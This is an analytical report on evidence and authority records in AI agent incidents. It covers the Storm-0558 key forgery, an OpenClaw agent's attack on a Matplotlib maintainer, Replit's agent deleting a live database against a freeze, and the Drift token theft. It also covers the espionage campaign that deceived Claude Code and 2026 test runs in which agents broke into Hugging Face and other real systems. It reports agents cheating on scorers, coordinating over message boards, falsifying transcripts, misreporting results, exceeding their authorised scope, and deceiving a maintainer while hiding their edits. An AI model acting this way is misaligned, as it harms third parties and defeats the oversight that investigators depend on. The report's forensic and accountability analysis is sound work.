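In May and June 2023, hackers broke into Microsoft's online email service and read the mail of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the main public account. The Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. It reports that the hackers, known as Storm-0558, are believed to be affiliated with the Chinese government.

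The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to make login tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to open business and government mailboxes too. Because the signatures were mathematically valid, the email service accepted tokens that Microsoft's identity system had never issued. Any log entry that attributed the access to the mailbox's owner was false when the system wrote it, and a hash chain would have preserved the error.

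The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that logged access to mailbox items. Its analysts had also written their own alert for unusual programs reading mail. Most other victims lacked that log, and Microsoft could turn it on only for future activity. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken its data on 21 June, but audit logs later showed access from 6 June. In Britain, investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft at first suspected that the hackers were stealing tokens from them.

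By 27 June Microsoft was confident that someone had forged tokens with the 2016 key, but it could not work out how they had got it. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months later Microsoft was still investigating. The Board found that Microsoft did not have the logs or other evidence to determine how or when the theft happened. It could have happened at any time in the roughly seven years between the key's creation and its first known misuse.

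Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) attributed the theft to a system crash in April 2021. According to the post, a snapshot of the crashed system contained the key, staff moved the snapshot to a less secure network, and the hackers compromised an engineer with access to it. Microsoft acknowledged that, because of its log retention policies, it had no logs of the theft itself, but called this the most probable route. Soon after publication, it realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. As of June 2026, the post contained no later finding.

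Investigators could therefore identify the credential and show that the mailbox owners had not authorised its use, but they could not trace how the hackers obtained it. A record of issued tokens would have helped detect forged ones. Google, for example, gives each credential a unique identifier where possible and records it in a database when issuing the credential, so a forged one has no matching entry. To find out how the key was stolen, Microsoft would have needed old logs of who had access to it.

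The Board recommended that cloud companies keep such logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and that they keep some of the most valuable records for ten years or more. It also wanted customers to get logs of access to their business data at no extra charge, kept for at least six months by default. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in a statement reposted on Vulners, said Microsoft would switch on the relevant logs automatically and extend the default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

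### How much to keep

The Board's rule for keys would also suit standing delegations. If the accounts manager gave a standing instruction in January and the company deleted all prompts after 30 days, the record of that grant would be gone by the September theft, even though the agent was still acting on it. The retention period for the record should start when the grant ends. The record is only a few lines of text, so keeping it for years takes almost no storage.

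Full transcripts take up far more space, partly because an agent's software resends the earlier text to the model at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the finished transcript has 100,000 tokens, but a log that saves the model's whole input at every step stores 2.55 million. Saving only the additions cuts that by a factor of about 25, though the log must then also record whenever the software shortened or summarised the earlier text.

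Privacy is a harder problem than storage. An agent that reads a company's inbox will copy suppliers' contracts and colleagues' sick notes into its log, and most of the people who wrote them never agreed to that. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe an attacker who causes an incident just so that the resulting report will disclose confidential information. They therefore distinguish the evidence a company saves from what it discloses. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for incident reports and complete ones for investigators who ask. They want logs to carry anonymised user identifiers, so the company would again have to keep a separate list of the names behind them.

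Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, which a company could extend after an incident or when an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts. For an agent that pays invoices, 30 days looks too short, since a supplier may take longer than that to chase a missing payment. Keeping everyone's email for six years looks hard to justify. EU law will require at least six months for some systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants material gradually may go unnoticed for longer. A company could reduce the problem by deleting old emails from the log but keeping their fingerprints. If the email provider later produced a copy of the thief's invoice, an investigator could check whether it was exactly the text the agent had read.

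## Incidents with deployed agents

Investigators of real incidents have rarely had the full set of records that Ezell and colleagues recommend. The problem with the agent's authority also differs between incidents. In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked a programmer, and nobody knew who ran it. In 2025, a coding agent exceeded its user's instructions, thieves stole the access that hundreds of companies had given to a chat agent, and a group of spies lied to a model about who they worked for.

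### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The account presented itself as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent on one's own machine. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. He wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent had searched the internet for his personal information and presented invented details as fact.

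The public evidence consisted of the agent's posts, the discussion of the rejected code, and the account's activity on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. News coverage was less reliable. Shambaugh found that an Ars Technica article attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. He collected the GitHub data with instructions from a reader, Robert Lehmann, and reported on The Shamblog that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The agent published the attack eight hours into that stretch. No person works like that, so the data is good evidence that software did the work. But it can't rule out that someone told the software to write the attack, since that instruction could have been a short message that took a few seconds to send.

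Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The operator could stay anonymous, but had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Matching keys would have been weak proof, though, because the agent could post from those accounts too.

Six days after the attack, someone posted anonymously on the agent's blog and said they were its operator. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that an agent could have written that post as well. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to schedule its own tasks and to blog frequently, and usually answered its questions about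 comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it.

If this is true, the agent had a very loose standing delegation. The operator had given it general permission to blog and reply to people, but no specific instruction for this post.

OpenClaw agents also have a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality. The version the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. This file came closest to a written grant of authority, but either the operator or the agent could have written the instructions in it.

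Shambaugh later gave his odds on The Shamblog:

- 75% that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval
- 20% that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it
- 5% that there was no agent and a person was pretending to be one.

He favoured the first partly because the long posts had appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. The operator's writing also differed from the agent's, even in the shape of the apostrophes. But the operator had an incentive to play down any involvement and could have made up the SOUL.md file.

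No public record confirms the operator's account. The agent published its own copy of SOUL.md, which matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator had access to the agent's blog, so the copies are not independent. The agent also wrote in a comment that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the attack. In the same comment, the agent seemed to say that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, concludes that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack.

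### What the operator's machine would have kept

Better evidence was probably on the operator's machine. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined a version of OpenClaw from about the time of the attack. They installed it on a virtual machine, performed a series of actions, and compared disk copies from before and after each one. Their results suggest where an investigator could have looked for it.

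| Question | Evidence on an OpenClaw machine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator ask for the post? | The transcript has every message to the agent, with its time. Messages sent through Telegram also carry the sender's name and ID. | The operator could edit the transcript |
| Did a scheduled task start it? | Each scheduled task has its own run history | A person may have set up the task |
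| Who wrote the line about not standing down? | The transcript includes the agent's own edits to files | Edits that a person makes directly don't appear |
| Why did the agent attack him? | The transcript may include the model's reasoning | Some providers supply only a summary, which may be inaccurate |

When an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the agent's instructions appear in the sub-agent's transcript under the label "user", as if a person had typed them. An investigator could easily blame the operator for these instructions, and would have to trace the sub-agent back to the agent that started it to avoid that mistake.

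Deleting an OpenClaw session renames its transcript file without erasing it. Editing a transcript is harder to detect. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with the separate runtime logs, since a tool call that appears only in the logs is a sign of tampering. But each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes logs more than 24 hours old, so the logs from the attack could easily have been gone by the time the operator came forward.

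The companies whose models the agent used would have had copies of the operator's messages that the operator couldn't edit. However, an investigator would have had to identify those companies and persuade or compel each one to cooperate before it deleted the data.

Gruber and Hilgert propose classifying an agent's actions as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or unclassifiable. By the operator's account, the attack would fall somewhere between an interpretation of "you respond" and the agent's own initiative, but the public evidence isn't enough to classify it.

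### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tested an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings to the agent in capital letters.

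The main public evidence is a set of screenshots that Lemkin posted on X. Replit presumably had a more complete log, but its public response was about fixes. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, warned that a rollback reverses the "AI conversation context" along with database changes, so a user who restored the data without first copying the conversation might lose part of the record of how the deletion happened.

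The principal was easy to identify because Lemkin had complained publicly under his own name. The scope of the agent's authority was also clear, since he had forbidden any changes. SFist (2025) reports that the agent admitted disregarding his directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

It is still unclear why the agent deleted the data. It wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". But it wrote this afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and might well have produced an apology and a human-sounding motive whatever the cause. It also wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements. An investigator could use the agent's explanation as a lead and check it against the log, which should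 show whether the queries came back empty and which commands followed. The log could not show whether the empty results, or anything like panic, caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced better rollback, a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything, and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a test release. SaaStr had not realised that its test version and its live product shared one database.

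These fixes help explain how the deletion was possible. The agent had access that allowed it to delete live data, and the freeze apparently existed only as words in the conversation. Replit's promise of a planning mode suggests that it had no setting to enforce a freeze. The system enforced only the agent's permissions, which were far broader than the scope Lemkin had set.

### The stolen Drift tokens

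In August 2025 thieves used access that companies had given to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software firm Salesloft. The companies had used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told the security news site The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

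Drift's model had no known part in the theft. The thieves wanted the authority that customers had granted to the product, and they used genuine tokens. A list of issued tokens could have exposed the forged ones in the 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service, but every token used here would have been on such a list. Salesforce's logs would connect the exports to Drift, and the records of the grant would show that a customer had knowingly approved the connection. Investigators who relied on these records would reach the wrong party, even though the records were accurate.

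Salesloft's account of the damage changed. In an early advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *Salesloft breached to steal OAuth tokens for Salesforce data-theft attacks*, it ruled out any effect on customers who didn't use the connection between Drift and Salesforce. But the thieves had also used Drift tokens to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. The security company Wiz then advised customers to treat every token in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens they knew about.

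Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* reports that the investigation traced the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account. Google attributes the campaign to "UNC6395", its label for a cluster of activity rather than a person or known group. People calling themselves "Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters" claimed responsibility, but ThaiCERT calls the claim unverified. Investigators could test such a claim much as Shambaugh wanted to test his operator, by asking for something only the real thieves would have.

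Drift's own activity log would have been the most useful record for telling the thieves' actions from legitimate ones. If Salesforce's log showed an export at 03:10 and Drift's log showed no task running then, the customer could conclude that someone else had used the token. This would work only if Salesloft kept such a log where the thieves couldn't alter it. Tying each token to a secret key on Drift's servers might have made the stolen tokens useless, unless the thieves had stolen the key too.

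### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The spies had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing clients' defences.

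Anthropic had much of the evidence that Shambaugh lacked, because the operators' requests passed through its systems. After detecting the activity in mid-September, it spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It then attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, but did not name any individuals.

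A provider can use its logs to link accounts and prove what their users asked for. Linking those users to a government normally requires other evidence, such as payment details, network addresses or information from other investigators. Anthropic did not publish the evidence for its attribution. Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, also objected that the report lacked indicators of compromise, technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Some outside researchers doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic suggested.

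Outsiders could not check the attribution or the 80–90% figure because Anthropic withheld some of the evidence. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting the victims or its detection methods. But outsiders also had reason to want to check, because Anthropic had to correct the first version of its report, which mentioned thousands of requests per second. The model had actually made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

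The transcripts were not a reliable record of the damage either. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. Investigators would have needed logs from the targeted organisations to find out what the spies had obtained.

The operators clearly instructed the agent, and the transcripts could prove it, but the operators could not give it permission to enter other people's systems. A real security tester gets written permission from the system's owner. If Anthropic had required permission signed with each target's own key before Claude could do such work, the operators would have had nothing valid to show, whereas a signature from the operators alone would only have proved that they told the lie.

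### How a record of the grant would have helped

| Incident | Problem with the authority | What stayed publicly unknown | Record that would have changed the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | Unknown principal | The operator's name, and whether the operator ordered the attack | The operator's messages and the edit history of SOUL.md, with a copy held by an outsider |
| Replit deletion | The agent exceeded a known principal's instruction | Why the agent deleted the data | A complete log of what the agent read and did, stored where a rollback couldn't affect it |
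| Drift theft | Thieves used a genuine grant | Who the thieves were | Drift's own log of its tasks, to compare with Salesforce's |
| Espionage campaign | The principal deceived the model | Who the operators were, and the evidence for the attribution | A permission signed by each target |

A signed record of the authority granted to the agent would have made the most difference in Shambaugh's case, but the operator wanted to stay anonymous and had no reason to create one. GitHub could have required a code identifying the person responsible before letting an agent post, as futures exchanges do for automated orders. The code would identify the operator but not show whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh has called for rules on tracing agents to their owners and for platforms to be obliged to enforce them.

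In the Replit incident, a signed grant would have added very little, since nobody disputed what Lemkin had said. Turning his freeze into a rule that the database enforced would have been more useful. The database would then have refused the command and logged the refusal, and investigators would have had no loss to explain.

Two of the agents described their own conduct, but neither description established whose authority the agent had acted on. The same problem arose when Wikipedia editors banned an agent that had been writing articles. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent complained in blog posts and said of its topics, "I chose them." An investigator would need the messages the agent had received to tell whether it chose the topics itself or a person suggested them. Companies had complete transcripts of such messages in 2026, when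 several of their agents broke into real systems during tests.

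## Agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each found that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations or people. The testers had launched these agents themselves and held their transcripts, so they had far better evidence than Shambaugh had about his attacker. They could often show which agent did what, and sometimes which other agent had asked for it. None of the published accounts identifies a person who asked for an attack on a real outside target.

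### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

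The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on the evening of 7 July and intended each to work alone. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, because the specified vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag.

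Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They all installed software from the same internal package store, where they noticed traces of one another's activity and found they could leave messages. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

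The agents had quickly worked out how to calculate any flag without hacking anything, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead, they looked for information about the scorer, and thought Hugging Face might have some. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers and began copying private data. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

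The agents used credentials that belonged to existing accounts, and they sent some of their requests through a cloud computer they had broken into, which an unrelated customer had rented. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs might have suspected the account holders or that customer.

The instructions in OpenAI's records allowed an agent to use only the specified vulnerability against its assigned target. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. These remarks suggest that the agents could have worked out the limits, but the prompt alone is enough to establish them.

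### Assignments that began with an agent

About ten hours after the main board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix that OpenAI redacted. The founder gave it a file of notes, and PHASEONE then sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

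Wijk and colleagues drew a tree of these assignments for 30 randomly chosen agents. Nine of them (30%) had at some point received work that led back to PHASEONE. Most of PHASEONE's assignments were about fooling the scorer. Other agents coordinated the break-in, though PHASEONE sent some related assignments once it was under way. The 30% therefore doesn't measure PHASEONE's share of the attack.

Many agents probably needed no assignment. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong, but the gap is large.

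The search for credentials shows how hard it can be to reconstruct even a short chain:

1. On 9 July the board's founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board about credentials.
2. An agent called MARB051 probably assigned the search to another, called 38148c.
3. On 10 July 38148c found two working credentials and posted them for everyone.

The evidence for the second step is a line in which 38148c told itself to report to "MARB". The inference is reasonable, but the published account contains no record of the assignment itself.

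OpenAI had authorised each agent directly to work on its own task. Nobody had put PHASEONE in charge of other agents, so it could not pass on OpenAI's authority by assigning them work. Its assignments can still help explain why an agent did something.

An investigator therefore has to trace requests and authority separately. A request to one of the nine agents traces back to PHASEONE, but that agent's authority traces back to whoever at OpenAI launched its run, and that person had asked for something else. In Dalugoda's design for delegation records, the first hop always follows a person's grant, but for PHASEONE's assignments there would be no such grant to put in an accurate record.

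The agents often treated the board as an authority anyway. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to control shared work. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. A researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they accepted instructions from strangers, but the inquiry did not cover training. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

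The board also let anyone post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began signing their messages digitally, and by the end of the day 19 had posted public keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures could expose an impostor but, like those on delegation records, didn't show that the signer was entitled to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

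It is harder to show that no person was behind an assignment than to find one who was, because the instruction could always be in a missing record. A message that somebody at OpenAI had typed onto the board might have looked much like an agent's. But the investigators could trace most messages to their authors. In a random sample of 100, they found the exact action that produced 93. For six others they identified only the likely agent, and for one they found nothing. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is good evidence that agents ran the board themselves, though it can't exclude an occasional human message.

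### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. The questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problems, or how training had produced the behaviour.

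OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days but invited the investigators back twice, and each visit changed the findings.

| Visit | Evidence | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more and the board's full 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files | A first draft, without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same data, with more time and answers about how OpenAI had selected it | The investigators found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
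| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with a simple search for use of the board | A nearly complete set, which let them trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was a sensible start but left out most of the relevant activity. Until the third visit, the investigators also thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a project, when it was the name of the agent assigning the work. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July, they would have missed the assignment tree.

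On the third visit, they also learned that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. Subtler cases may have escaped notice. This strengthens the case for keeping the log out of the agent's reach.

Other evidence was missing or inaccessible. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, but OpenAI erased it on 6 July while replacing the package store after a security problem. As with Replit's rollback, a repair could destroy part of the record. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they could not test what its agents would have done under different instructions.

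The transcripts did not record the time of each action, which investigators need to tell who asked first. Wijk and colleagues estimated these times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In tests the median error was about 12 seconds, but estimates could be off by hours where clock readings were sparse.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, searching the transcripts and summarising them. About 5% of the attackers were based on the same model. The investigators' agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an attacker had disguised malicious code with a misleading description. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, though they noticed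 no case of it. They also thought they could not have done the work in six days without the model.

### Who controlled the inquiry

The terms of the inquiry give reasons to question its independence. OpenAI set the period under investigation and supplied the data. It could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues' PDF version of the report adds that Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, so the two organisations did not run separate inquiries.

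The investigators disclose that METR needs good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, however, and say that OpenAI made no unmarked redaction that was important to them. They also credit OpenAI with sharing more data whenever they found gaps.

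That reply is fairly convincing about the findings they published, several of which embarrass OpenAI. It is less reassuring about what was left out, because OpenAI had a say in the questions. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't get that say in an accident inquiry. An investigator looking for human responsibility would start with who at OpenAI approved the restart of the tests on 7 July and what those people knew about the earlier message boards, but none of the seven questions covered either.

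OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, and drew partly on the outside inquiry. Wijk and colleagues had not seen the report beforehand, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI had also said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised boards in training since May, and that a compromise of its own infrastructure had continued after 13 July. Both matters fell outside the investigators' scope. The compromise could affect their evidence, because OpenAI collected its copy of the board on 20 July, when agents probably already had enough access to delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that any had done so.

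### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI first disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found break-ins at three organisations. The company Irregular had built the tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company noticed until Anthropic's search.

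The search missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
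| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials | Its reasoning explained the signs away |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its assigned target shut down | It eventually recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |

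After the fourth incident was discovered, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the first automated search had also seemed thorough.

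Anthropic could find these incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. After the first search, it reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, its usual retention period for customers' API data, the transcript of the January run would have been gone long before anyone looked for it.

The scope of the model's authority is less certain here than in the OpenAI case. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack or where it could look for the flag. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. Anthropic later concluded that this was reckless, but the model violated no written limit on targets. The statement that it had no internet access described its surroundings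 incorrectly and did not forbid anything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, as a remedy, the company has asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This small change helps an investigator because the new wording still limits what the agent may do if a technician leaves a connection open, which would make the old wording false.

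The limits of each test also depended on two companies. Irregular chose the fictional company whose name matched a real one, and Anthropic wrote the prompt. To find out who should have closed the connection, an investigator would need the messages and specifications the companies exchanged, which no agent's transcript would include. Anthropic approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to prevent another incident, but it doesn't explain how the misunderstanding arose.

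Anthropic later changed its explanation of the models' behaviour in the same events. In July it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had believed the real systems were simulated. In September, after further analysis that included rerunning edited transcripts, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

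By then Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR was to have wide access to transcripts, including some from before or after the incidents, and to employees, who could share confidential information with it. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that part of its account.

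### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

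The worst case involved an open-source project to which an agent submitted malicious code. The agent invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's page alone could therefore have misled an investigator, but AISI had its own record of the run. AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

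The agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. An account name could therefore refer to several agents, like a company's shared credential, and only the separate transcripts would show which one had acted.

AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. It acknowledged in its technical report, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they could not do online. AISI judged the 19 actions against limits that it had in mind but had not fully written down. A mistake in some prompts had also led agents to think that no solution existed within the intended scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because an agent acted the same way in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

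Scientific American reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without a specific instruction to do so. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it took them to be part of a fictional test, and its analysis gave "a mixed picture". It also could not estimate how likely such behaviour was outside these tests. In August it was still working out the scope of an independent review with METR.

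### Permission to test and permission to attack

The testers could authorise attacks on systems that belonged to the exercise but, like the spies who used Claude Code, could not authorise attacks on other people's systems.

| Tester | What the tester could authorise | Written limits | Whose permission was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks on the ExploitGym target programs | Only the specified vulnerability | Hugging Face, and the customer whose rented computer the agents used |
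| Anthropic | Attacks on the fictional companies that Irregular had built | None on targets | The organisations whose systems the models entered |
| AISI | Attacks on its simulated network | No explicit list of forbidden actions online | The project's maintainers and the other people the agents targeted |

If Anthropic had mistakenly typed the real company's web address into Opus 4.7's prompt, the attack would have been within the scope of the instruction, and an investigator would have much less reason to criticise the model. The company still wouldn't have agreed to the attack. The investigator needs to see the tester's instruction to judge whether the agent exceeded the authority it was given, and any permission from the system's owner to judge whether the tester had that authority to give.

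For most tests the second record would be easy to create. The tester could list the machines it owns or has written permission to attack, and block connections to anything else. AISI is now building finer network controls for its exercises, and Anthropic wants a monitor that checks each run against the permitted scope and stops any that leaves it. If these controls also logged each blocked attempt, investigators could see when an agent first tried to reach an outside system.

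AISI opened its connection on purpose, and Anthropic left one open by accident. The difference matters for judging how careful each was, but it doesn't affect whether the agents had permission, because an open connection shows only that an agent could reach a system.

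## Tests of tracing harm through an agent's records

Even when a transcript is complete, someone has to read it, and the outside investigators at OpenAI needed three visits and a lot of help from AI agents to understand the one they examined. Researchers have tested how well models can do this, mostly on failed runs whose cause people have already identified. The best models now usually identify the agent that caused the failure but often miss the exact step. None of these tests covers who authorised the agent, so other researchers have proposed ways to measure or preserve that part of the record.

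### The agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A failure here means a wrong final answer to a task, such as finding a fact on the web. Three experts labelled each run with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

An action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting the system carry on, would make the failed run succeed. If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts.

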